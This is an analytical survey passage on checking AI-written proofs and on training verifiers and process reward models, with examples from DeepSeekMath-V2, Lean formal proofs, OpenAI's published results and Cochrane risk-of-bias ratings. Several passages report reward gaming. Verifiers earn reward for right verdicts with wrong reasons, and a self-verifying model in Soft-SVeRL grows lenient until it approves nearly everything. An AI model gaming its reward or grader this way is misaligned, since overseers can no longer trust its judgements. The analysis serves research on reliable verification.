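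Some apparent false flags are errors that the experts missed. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases from IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded olympiad solutions, in which a model had rejected a proof that received full marks. They judged that 9 of 20 such rejections by GPT-5 identified a critical error, 9 identified a minor fault and 2 were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, they judged 18 of 20 to be nonsense. Huang and colleagues were defending their own method, and others might classify some cases differently. But if they are roughly right, expert labels are no longer accurate enough to measure the best verifiers. The disagreement about rigour also applies to the minor faults, since whether to reject those proofs depends on the standard.

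### Training a verifier on experts' scores

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a model from DeepSeek that writes proofs and grades them. Shao and colleagues began with 17,503 problems from a contest mathematics website. An earlier model wrote proofs for these problems, and experts scored a random sample. A complete, rigorous proof got 1, one with sound logic but minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap got 0. The experts' scores apply to whole proofs. Any verdicts on particular steps are in the verifier's written analysis, which lists the faults it found before giving its own score.

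The verifier learned by reinforcement learning. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, its reward was

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 earns 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score, not on the reasons given for it. Suppose a flawed version of the earlier proof picks any prime p up to n and claims that p appears exactly once in the factorization of n!. That fails for 4! = 24, in which 2 appears three times. If the expert and the verifier both give the proof 0, the verifier earns the full reward even if it objects only to the correct statement about primes in squares. A model that uses this objection to revise the proof will change a correct part of it.

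Shao and colleagues added a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier, to check the first one's analysis. Experts scored a set of analyses by whether the reported faults were real and justified the verdict, and the meta-verifier learned from those scores. The first verifier's reward became

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. An analysis that rests on invented faults should now earn little or nothing, even if its verdict is right. The average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier itself measured this quality, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

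Kong and colleagues' results suggest that right verdicts with wrong reasons are common. When they required the reasons to be right as well, GPT-5.5's share of correctly rejected proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. Their meta-verifier judged each model's reasons by comparing them with an expert's written analysis, which makes the task easier, and it agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. Rewarding only the verdict can also damage the writing. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), a verifier trained this way began to repeat phrases and give abrupt verdicts. Some of those verdicts were right by chance and earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour until the researchers added another model to screen the text.

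The proof writer's reward came from the trained verifier. The writer had to produce a proof and then grade it:

R = R_format · (0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score, and R_meta is the quality of the writer's self-assessment. When the verifier is right, the reward favors honest self-assessment. A writer that gives a worthless proof 1 earns 0, while one that gives it 0 and explains why earns up to 0.24. But if the verifier wrongly gives the proof 1, a writer that gives it 0 because of a fatal flaw earns 0.76, while one that gives it 1 can earn 1.

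### Labels from the system itself

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder for experts to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier writes several independent analyses of each new proof. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks that analysis several times, and it stands if most checks confirm it.

Suppose three of eight analyses give a proof 0, one gives it 0.5 and four give it 1. Suppose also that the system requires two confirmed analyses. If the checks confirm at least two of the analyses that gave 0, the label is 0. If they confirm none of the four analyses that reported faults, the label is 1. If they confirm only one, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements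 in quality checks, but they give no figure.

A label of 1 means only that the system found no fault it could confirm. Running more analyses helps catch faults that the verifier sometimes detects, but not those it never detects, because q in the earlier formula is then zero. The proof gets a label of 1, and training on that label reinforces the verifier's tendency to accept such faults.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes another danger when one model writes answers, verifies them and learns from the result. The model can raise its reward by becoming a more lenient verifier instead of writing better answers, and eventually it approves nearly everything. DeepSeekMath-V2 is partly protected because Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first and then used it to score a separate writer. But the writer started as a copy of the verifier, so the two are still likely to miss some of the same errors.

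The early rounds still relied on experts' scores and their assessments of the analyses. At the end, experts graded the system's best proofs for three competitions with 24 problems in total. The system solved 5 of 6 problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Each fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 of the system's own verification attempts. These results are strong evidence that the training worked. They are less informative about the accuracy of the automatic labels, because experts saw only the system's top-ranked proofs on a small number of problems. Shao and colleagues' comparison with other models on 91 school-level problems is weaker evidence than the expert grading, because their own verifier graded the proofs.

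*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using a search like DeepSeek's with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Official graders gave the system's IMO 2026 solutions 30 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The system's own verifiers had estimated about 32, as had a separate jury of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot the models share. Two points are weak evidence for that, but they show that models from other companies can make the same error as the system they check.

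Moshkov and colleagues also compared rules for accepting a proof, using 300 proofs and treating the jury's verdicts as correct. The specialists in the table are two versions of the model trained further on proofs, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning.

| Rule for accepting a proof | False passes | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| General model, all 8 judgements | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist, all 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
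| Imitation specialist, all 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists, all 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both specialists, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

They chose the rule with 1.1% false passes. In a search, a false pass ends the search with a wrong proof, while a false flag usually only wastes time, because the system keeps the proof and may improve it. The same rule would produce poor training labels, since it rejects four of every five sound proofs.

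It still accepted one proof that the jury gave 0. The proof relied on a false symmetry, and a counterexample refutes the value it claims is optimal. Both specialists and the general model had given the proof full marks in all 24 of their judgements. Anyone can check the counterexample, so the evidence of error doesn't depend on trusting the jury.

### Checking a proof in parts

Barkallah and colleagues try to make errors easier to see by rewriting the proof before checking it. In their method, pseudo-formalization, a language model divides a proof into modules. Each module states its premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary language. The format also records which other modules each one relies on and does not allow circular arguments.

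One module of the earlier proof could have the premise that p is a prime greater than n/2 and at most n, and the conclusion that p appears exactly once in the factorisation of n!. In the flawed version, the premise would be only that p is a prime up to n. A checker that reads only this module can detect that the premise is too weak to support the conclusion.

The checker is given each module with its premises and the conclusions it relies on, and treats those conclusions as correct, so an error in one module doesn't count against the modules that depend on it. Another model then combines the reports into verdicts at whatever level of strictness the user chooses. For Hard2Verify, it also converts them into labels for the original steps. The whole process runs several times, and any single run can reject the proof.

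In one solution to an IMO 2024 problem, an early result shows that a set S cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, which doesn't follow because S could contain 1 and −2. In a long proof, a reader may remember the early result as stronger than it is. The module places the exact statement next to the argument that uses it, and the checker caught the mistake.

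On Hard2Verify, the method found about as many wrong steps as GPT-5.4 mini reading the original proofs, but it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. It was also much better at recognising which proofs contained an error, though not consistently more precise. Versions that left out the modules and graded the original steps one at a time did worse, which suggests the rewriting itself helps, not just the closer attention to each step.

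Barkallah and colleagues also tested the method on research mathematics, using 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. The method found more of these errors than direct reading did, and it raised fewer flags that matched none of them. Some of the unmatched flags may be real errors that the authors never disclosed. Even with eight runs, both approaches missed roughly 40% of the corrected errors.

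A smaller test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems on which expert referees had agreed. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, one run of the method found 66% of the 24 errors the referees had identified, compared with 54% for direct reading, at almost the same precision. The difference is about three errors, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The result also depends on the model translating the proof faithfully. If the model fills a gap while rewriting, the checker may approve a proof that is better than the one submitted. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this risk by having a model compare the translation with the original and repair any differences, but that comparison also requires judgement. Unlike a proof in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, a pseudo-formal proof can pass every check and still be wrong.

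## Formal proofs: what the checker settles and what people must read

The argument over how much a proof must justify ends if the proof leaves nothing out. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined such a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Mathematicians don't write this way because it would take far too long, but a computer can fill in the small steps. Lean, the most popular program for this, has different rules but works on the same principle. A small part of it, called the kernel, checks every inference and accepts a proof only if they all follow the rules.

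### A valid proof of the wrong statement

This example, adapted from the slides *Lean*, defines an odd number as one that equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. It then proves that the square of an odd number is odd:

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  refine ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, ?_⟩
  rw [hk]
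  ring
```

The first line of the proof takes the k for which n = 2k + 1. The second gives 2k² + 2k as the corresponding number for n². The third replaces n with 2k + 1, and the last uses algebra to show that (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. Lean builds a complete proof from these commands, and the kernel checks it. If the second line had given 2k² + k, the algebra would have failed and Lean would have rejected the proof.

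Suppose someone wants to prove that no odd number above 1 is perfect, an old question in number theory. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. They write this definition in Lean but forget "other than itself". The proof then takes a few lines. Any number n above 1 has both 1 and n among its divisors, so its divisors add up to at least n + 1, and n isn't perfect by this definition. Every inference is valid, and the kernel accepts the proof. But no number above 1 has the property as written, so we learn nothing about perfect numbers from the theorem.

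Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. The manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends a tool called comparator for them. Someone first writes a trusted "challenge" file containing the statements without proofs. Comparator then checks that the submitted file proves exactly those statements, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that several independently written kernels accept it.

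Kernels can have bugs too. The release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* describes one that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even with comparator. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug. A wrong definition in the challenge file is a more ordinary mistake, and it would pass all these checks.

### Validity, fidelity and significance

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) separates three layers of verification. Derivational validity means every inference follows the rules. Representational fidelity means the formal statement, with all its definitions, expresses the intended question. Epistemic significance covers whether the result is new and matters. A machine can check validity, but an expert must check fidelity, and the research community must judge significance.

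They argue that checking fidelity can't be made mechanical, even in principle, because a program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement. Someone would first have to translate the question into that second statement, and that translation would need checking too. At some point a person has to judge whether a piece of formal text means what mathematicians mean.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that the last step needs a person. Programs can do much of the earlier work. Lean's mathematical library already defines a perfect number as one that equals the sum of its divisors, excluding the number itself. Lean can prove that the author's definition is not equivalent, because 6 satisfies only the library's.

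*Beyond Compilation* (2026) used Lean in this way to test a learned judge. GPT-5.2 graded Lean translations of textbook statements, and in ten cases it accepted one model's translation and rejected another's translation of the same statement. Lean proved the two equivalent in nine of the ten. One pair had identical text, yet the judge gave one copy 10 and the other 2. Any two true theorems are logically equivalent, so equivalence alone doesn't show that two statements mean the same thing, but these proofs worked by unfolding definitions or matching hypotheses and conclusions directly. *M2F* (2026), a system that translates whole textbooks into Lean, relies on a human expert to compare each statement with its source, because a model that reviews statements may make the same errors as the model that wrote them.

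Careful people also make these errors. Kallel and El Louadi cite the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The project bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. The intended claim has a single constant c for all packings, but the project's version allowed a different c for each. For any one packing, c/r still shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so the bound has the same limit. But the weaker version doesn't guarantee that a single ball size brings the bound close to π/√18 for every packing.

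### What people had to read in OpenAI's ten results

In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

OpenAI put the Lean statements in twelve separate files so that others could check them. Kallel and El Louadi found that the statements take up 55.6 KB and the proofs 20.6 MB, so people need to read only about 0.26% of the material to judge the statements' fidelity.

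That small part is harder to read than its length suggests. The twelve files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions written for the purpose, although every file imports Lean's mathematical library. The number varies a lot between problems:

| Problem | Purpose-made definitions |
|---|---|
| Spherical codes | 60 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 |
| Non-sofic groups | 3 |
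| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 3 |

The closest vector file, for example, defines its own Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer, and its own version of NP, a standard class of problems. Its theorem is that a certain problem is hard, but only in the sense given by these definitions.

A purpose-made definition isn't an error. Kallel and El Louadi don't say how many of the 218 had an equivalent in the library. Where an equivalent exists, OpenAI could have used it or proved that the two definitions agree, leaving less for people to judge.

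*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's criteria for accepting an important Lean proof. One is that the proof should match a trusted, canonical statement. Here OpenAI supplied both the statements and the proofs. Its records list the review status as "agent-reviewed" and don't list a human expert who compared the statements with the original problems. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that someone may have made this comparison without recording it.

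Other people examined the results afterwards. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments covering all ten results and found no confirmed error in a main theorem. They had helped run the project that produced the assessments, which differ in depth. They also point out that the theorem in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement described in the announcement can all differ, and that the certificate covers only the theorem in Lean.

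A faulty copy of a proof can mislead the people checking it. In one of the assessments, reviewers objected that a lemma in the result on quantum games had a condition the wrong way round. The manuscript's condition concerned the probability of failure, written as the symbol for success with a bar over it, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

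### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

The Lean certificate didn't prevent a dispute over one of the ten results, which concerns groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Each group has a von Neumann algebra, a larger object constructed from it, and different groups may have the same algebra. Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* explains that the conjecture was that this can't happen for countable groups that satisfy two conditions. One is a technical requirement called Kazhdan's property (T). The other, ICC, requires the group to be infinite and every element g except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements of the form hgh⁻¹ for h in the group.

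OpenAI's formal theorem states that infinitely many different groups satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra. Kallel and El Louadi describe what followed. Within a day, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups were not ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it, and commentators found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. The institution named on the critique seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-generated. Some people asked language models which side was right. After four weeks the dispute was still unresolved, and no specialist had publicly gone through the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

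According to Kallel and El Louadi, the disagreement is about whether the lemmas that establish the ICC condition apply to the groups constructed. They also report that the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the objection can't be right about the Lean proof, because the kernel has checked every use of every lemma in showing that the groups in the file satisfy the condition. A kernel bug could in principle undermine this check, and the files specify Lean 4.32.0, which predates the July fix for one such bug. But exploiting that bug requires a deliberately malicious program, and OpenAI also set up a second kernel.

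The critique could still have found a gap in the manuscript, or a difference between the groups in the manuscript and those in the file, but neither would overturn the formal disproof. The formal theorem asserts that suitable groups exist, so it doesn't matter which ones the proof uses. The only serious question left is whether the statement's other definitions are right, which is a question about fidelity.

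One of those definitions, property (T), does need an expert's attention. It is a condition on all the ways a group can act on certain spaces. Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels to avoid paradoxes, and the statement covers only spaces on the same level as the group. This is probably harmless, because for a countable group the spaces on the lowest level should be enough to test the property. But the kernel doesn't check this, and Kallel and El Louadi leave it for an expert to settle.

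Two other papers have since given counterexamples, so the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's definitions are wrong. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives one and describes OpenAI's groups as satisfying both conditions. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, on Anthropic's website, gives another. Each paper gives only one pair of groups, so the stronger claim about an infinite family still depends on OpenAI's work.

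### Whether people also have to understand the proof

Some people think a checked proof settles whether a theorem is true, so nobody needs to follow the argument. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) takes this view of lemmas, saying that researchers can now leave them to AI without worrying that it has made something up. Nesterov compares proofs to software. People accept a chess-playing neural network as a working program even though nobody can explain how it beats a grandmaster, and they could accept a proof that nobody understands on the same grounds.

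Others think that a proof should also give people understanding. De Toffoli and Duede responded to the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because anyone with the training can, in principle, go through one without taking another person's word for it. A proof allows this only if it is intelligible. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product.

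In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman takes a position between these views. He was responding to 722 articles that OpenAI released in October 2026, many of them with Lean files. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

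Much of this disagreement is about what mathematics is for. Those who rely on the checker have the better case on the narrower question of whether a theorem is true, provided the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because the checker treats every line the same way while human referees miss errors in long arguments.

But understanding a proof also helps with fidelity. A reader who follows a proof line by line has to know what it is about, and will often notice a wrong definition. Kallel and El Louadi point out that machine checking removes this incidental check. Anyone who read the short proof about perfect numbers would probably think of 6 and see that something was wrong.

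### Labelling steps with formal tools

Formal tools can label the steps for training a process reward model (PRM) without human readers or sampled continuations. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) described an early method, which labelled steps by where Lean's compiler reported the first error. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues had models write solutions in a formal language and used a program to label every step, in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025).

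Their simplest example has three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A. The task is to decide whether C follows. Suppose a model answers yes and gives two steps:

1. A is true and A implies B, so B is true.
2. B is true and A implies B, so C is true.

To check a step, a solver looks for a case in which everything the step cites is true but its conclusion is false. No such case exists for step 1. For step 2, A and B can be true while C is false, so the solver marks the step wrong. The model cited "A implies B" where it needed "B implies C". The answer is still right because C follows from the three premises, so a check on the final answer would pass this solution. A rollout label would probably pass the step.

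Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps, of which half were wrong. The solver Z3 checked the 20,000 steps from logic problems, and Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, checked the 20,000 from formal proofs about school word problems.

PRMs trained on these labels also got better at judging solutions written in words. Kamoi and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a PRM scores a randomly chosen sound step above a randomly chosen flawed one. On ProcessBench, AUROC rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a PRM based on Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. The gain was much smaller when the PRM picked one of seven solutions to a mathematics problem. Accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen.

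The labels are exact because the steps were written in a formal language from the start, so nobody had to translate them. But the training data is limited to problems that a model can solve in a formal language, in this case logic puzzles and school arithmetic.

The PRMs also seem to have learned the formal tools' strictness. One problem asks for the whole number x for which 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9. A solution rounded 245/45 to 5.44, which doesn't affect the answer, 5. The model scored this step 1.00 before the training and 0.68 after.

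### What translation can change

Most reasoning is in words, so a person or a model has to translate a step into a formal language before a proof checker can label it. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes two ways the label can then be misleading.

The formal version may test a different inference from the one the model made. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the translator gives the solver all three premises for step 2 instead of only those the step cites. The solver will pass the step because C follows from the three premises, even though the reason the model gave is wrong. The error behind this false pass is in the translation, not the solver.

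The formal version may also differ in meaning from the original. Suppose a solution says that 8 and 15 have no common factor. This is literally false, because 1 divides both, so a literal translation leads the checker to flag a sound step as wrong. A translator can avoid this by adding "other than 1". But a translator that fills in what the writer probably meant may also correct a real mistake, as can happen in pseudo-formalization, and the checker will then pass a step that the writer never wrote.

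A failed attempt at a proof is harder to interpret than a successful one. The step may be false, the program searching for a proof may not be good enough, or the translation may be wrong. Only a disproof, such as a counterexample, shows that the translated claim is false. Some steps, such as a decision to try small cases first, make no claim that a tool could prove or disprove.

*FaithSieve* therefore counts a Lean result as strong evidence only if the formal statement covers the same inference as the original step and has the same meaning. Lean can't check either condition, so the label is only as reliable as the translation.

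## Risk-of-bias ratings in medicine: fixed rules applied to judged answers

Medical reviewers have a problem similar to that of the translators who prepare proofs for Lean. A systematic review gathers the trials of a treatment and combines their results. Before combining them, the reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias, the risk that a flaw in how researchers ran or reported the trial distorted its result. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes such reviews, has a standard tool for this. The current version, RoB 2, covers five domains of bias, such as missing data and selective reporting. For each domain, reviewers answer a few set questions, and a published decision tree turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

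A short program can apply the tree without error. The answers have to come from someone who has read the trial report.

### Three questions about one trial

*Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, the official guidance (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019), mentions a 1948 trial of anticoagulants after heart attacks. Patients admitted on odd dates got the new drug, and those admitted on even dates got the usual treatment. The groups should have been about the same size, but they had 589 and 442 patients.

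The randomisation domain has three questions:

1. Was the allocation sequence random? The guidance lists allocation by date among its examples of a non-random method, so the answer is no.
2. Was the sequence concealed until patients had joined the trial? Any doctor with a calendar knew which treatment the next patient would get, so the answer is no.
3. Did differences between the groups suggest a problem with the randomisation? Chance would produce such unequal groups far less than once in a thousand trials, so the answer is yes. Doctors may have steered patients towards the odd dates.

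The second answer alone is enough for a rating of high risk. None of the three takes much judgement here.

Suppose the groups in another trial look balanced, but the researchers write only that they assigned patients at random using sealed envelopes. The guidance also requires the envelopes to be opaque, numbered, tamper-proof and opened in order. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that reports rarely include this much detail. The reviewer therefore has to judge how likely it is that nobody could look inside the envelopes, and can answer yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information.

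| Answer on concealment | Rating from the tree |
|---|---|
| Probably yes | Low risk |
| No information | Some concerns |
| Probably no | High risk |

One judgement about envelopes can therefore produce any of the three ratings. The reviewer's opinion of the research team can also affect that judgement. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), lets reviewers answer "probably yes" on concealment when an experienced trials unit left out the details.

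Reviewers may also override the tree's proposed rating if they give their reasons. For example, if the methods seem sound but the groups are badly unbalanced, the tree gives "some concerns", but the guidance allows reviewers to investigate and settle on low or high risk. They may also rate a trial as high risk overall if it raised some concerns in several domains.

### How far raters agree

The most detailed figures are for Cochrane's first tool, introduced in 2008, which had no decision trees. Reviewers simply rated each domain as low, unclear or high risk. da Costa, Resta and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, cite an earlier study in which kappa ranged from 0.13 for selective reporting to 0.74 for sequence generation. Sequence generation is probably easier to agree on because researchers usually describe it in a sentence or two, while a reviewer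 who suspects selective reporting has to work out what the researchers left out.

Da Costa and colleagues add that their own team had reached higher agreement, and suggest this was because the team had written specific decision rules beforehand and trained its raters intensively. Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014) report the results in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*. The team rated 109 physical therapy trials that Cochrane reviewers had already rated. The table shows kappa between team members, and then between the team's agreed ratings and Cochrane's.

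| Domain | Within the team | Team and Cochrane |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Incomplete data | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Selective reporting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Other bias | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Overall rating | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The team's members agreed fairly well with each other, but their overall ratings agreed with Cochrane's hardly more than by chance. Cochrane's reviewers rated 66 trials as high risk, compared with the team's 31. One of the team's rules was to rate a trial as high risk for selective reporting if more than 70% of its secondary outcomes were missing from the methods or results. A rule like this makes ratings consistent within a team, but another team could reasonably choose 50%, or no threshold at all.

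Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the two sides sometimes rated different results. Twelve of the 17 Cochrane reviews did not clearly specify which outcome their ratings applied to. Even so, agreement was good on sequence generation, though not on concealment.

*RoB 2* (2019), the paper that introduced the current tool, lists modest reliability among the problems with the old one. The added questions and decision trees don't seem to have solved this. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters applied the new tool independently, and their agreement on the overall rating had a kappa of only 0.16.

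Written instructions helped in a later study by Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*. The raters spent about 40 hours on calibration and on writing instructions for their review. Their chance-corrected agreement on the overall rating was then 0.11 for the first five studies and 0.42 for the next 11, and the time per study fell from 168.5 to 41 minutes. The samples are small, and the figures again measure agreement within one team.

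### A reward for each answer

Pronesti, Belz and Hou (*Beyond Outcome Verification*, 2026) used risk-of-bias ratings to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. They call their method verifiable process reward models, although the scorer is a program rather than a trained model. As with the chess rewards, the program compares each part of the language model's analysis with a reference.

The model reads a full trial report and rates the risk of bias in one domain. For sequence generation, it must work through four named steps, each with a short list of permitted answers: whether the researchers reported a method, whether the method was random, whether anyone could have predicted the sequence, and whether the groups were unbalanced at the start. The model then rates the risk as low, moderate or high.

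The reward for step t is

r_t = a_t · N_t + b_t · L_t

N_t and L_t are scores from 0 to 1 for choosing the right step and giving the right answer, and a_t and b_t are preset weights. The total reward is

R = Σ r_t + r_label

where r_label is the outcome reward for matching the reviewers' rating.

One of the trials tested stem cell transplants for Crohn's disease. The stored answers are "reported", "random", "unpredictable" and "none" (no imbalance), and the rating is low risk. If every weight is 0.5 and the right rating is worth 1, a perfect response earns 5. A model that answers "predictable" but gets everything else right earns 4.5, although its response contradicts itself, because the paper's decision tree gives a predictable sequence a moderate rating. If the model had followed the tree from its wrong answer, it would have earned only 3.5. So the reward encourages coherence only indirectly,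 by rewarding answers and ratings that usually fit together.

Pronesti and colleagues also prove that training favours correct reasoning. For each trial report, the model writes 16 responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a share p of responses are correct and earn μ_c on average, while the rest earn μ_i, the overall average is m = p · μ_c + (1 − p) · μ_i, and therefore

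μ_c − m = (1 − p) · (μ_c − μ_i)

The proof assumes that μ_c is greater than μ_i, which implies that correct responses are above average. If "correct" means accurate about the trial, this assumption depends on the stored answers being right.

### Who wrote the stored answers

Reviewers assigned the final ratings in published reviews, but a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the answers to the individual steps. Pronesti and colleagues gave it the trial report and the reviewers' rating, and asked for a reasoning trace that would justify the rating. The step answers are therefore a guess at how someone might have reached that rating.

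This can go wrong when the reviewers knew something that isn't in the report. Suppose a trial's researchers told the reviewers by email that they had alternated patients between treatments, and the reviewers rated the trial as high risk for that reason. Llama is given only the report and the "high risk" rating, so it may pick "non-random" because that makes the trace match the rating. Training would then reward the smaller model for giving the same answer without evidence.

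Two master's students in natural language processing checked 20 of the traces and found all 20 coherent and 96.7% of the answers correct. With a sample this small, as many as one in seven traces could still be faulty. The students also saw each answer before judging it, which made them much more likely to agree with it than if they had answered the question themselves. Since trained reviewers disagree so often on these questions, more than one answer will often look acceptable. The check shows that Llama's answers were plausible, but not that independent experts would have given the same ones.

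The decision tree also differs slightly from Cochrane's. Pronesti and colleagues attribute their rules to RoB 2, but their first six domains are those of the older tool, as a side-by-side list in Cochrane workshop slides (2018) shows. RoB 2 considers sequence generation and concealment together. It can rate a trial as low risk even when the researchers didn't describe the sequence, if they concealed it well and the groups show no sign of a problem. The printed tree rates that trial as moderate for sequence generation at the first step.

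"Verifiable" here means that a program can confirm that the model's answer matches the stored one, not that the answer is true of the trial. A computation produced the stored values for the engineering problems, but here they are judged labels from a model that already had the conclusion. Because the labels are stored before training, the model being trained can't raise its reward by writing more persuasively, as it could with a learned judge, but it can still learn to repeat Llama's mistakes.

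### What the step rewards added

Pronesti and colleagues tested the trained models on CochraneForest, a set of ratings from Cochrane reviews, and on two test sets from the RoBBR benchmark. The table gives the percentage of ratings that matched the reviewers'.

| Training | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | RoBBR, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 35.8 | 36.4 |
| Outcome reward | 81.5 | 63.1 | 56.8 |
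| Outcome and step rewards | 87.9 | 65.2 | 60.7 |

The outcome reward accounts for most of the improvement. Step rewards added 6.4 percentage points on CochraneForest, 2.1 on the other Cochrane reviews and 3.9 on reviews from elsewhere. With a second training algorithm, DAPO, they added only 2.4, 0.5 and 1.3 points.

The CochraneForest scores may be too high. Pronesti and colleagues say they built their training data on CochraneForest and an extended version of it, and don't describe checking for trials that appear in both the training and test data. The reviews from outside Cochrane are a better test of whether the method works on new material.

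They also tried removing parts of the reward, again on CochraneForest:

| Step reward | Without outcome reward | With outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| For choosing the right steps only | 34.4 | 83.1 |
| For the right steps and answers | 40.2 | 87.9 |

Rewarding the choice of steps did little, which isn't surprising because the prompt already lists them. The 40.2% is more puzzling, since a model that had learned the right answers and the tree should also get most ratings right. But the prompt doesn't include the tree, and without an outcome reward nothing taught the model how to get from its answers to a rating. Applying the tree to those answers with a program would have shown whether the wrong ratings came from the answers or the last step, but the paper doesn't include this test.

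Pronesti and colleagues write that adding a learned judge's step scores substantially improved on outcome-only training, but their table contradicts this. It lists accuracy as 81.5% with the outcome reward alone, 78.2% with a general language model as the judge, and 76.8% with a process reward model for medical reasoning as the judge.

That would be a useful warning about noisy step labels, but it wouldn't show that programs are better than judges in general. The program had an answer key written by a model that knew each trial's rating, while the judges apparently had to assess the steps without one.

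### Whether the rating follows from the answers

A program can check, without any stored labels, whether the model's rating is the one the tree gives for the model's own answers. Pronesti and colleagues call this coherence. Coherence was 89.5% for the model trained with step rewards and between 36.2% and 50.7% for three much larger models without this training. The larger models had the same prompt, without the tree, so they may have combined their answers sensibly by some other rule. There is also no coherence figure for the model trained only on outcomes, so it isn't clear how much of the coherence came from the step rewards.

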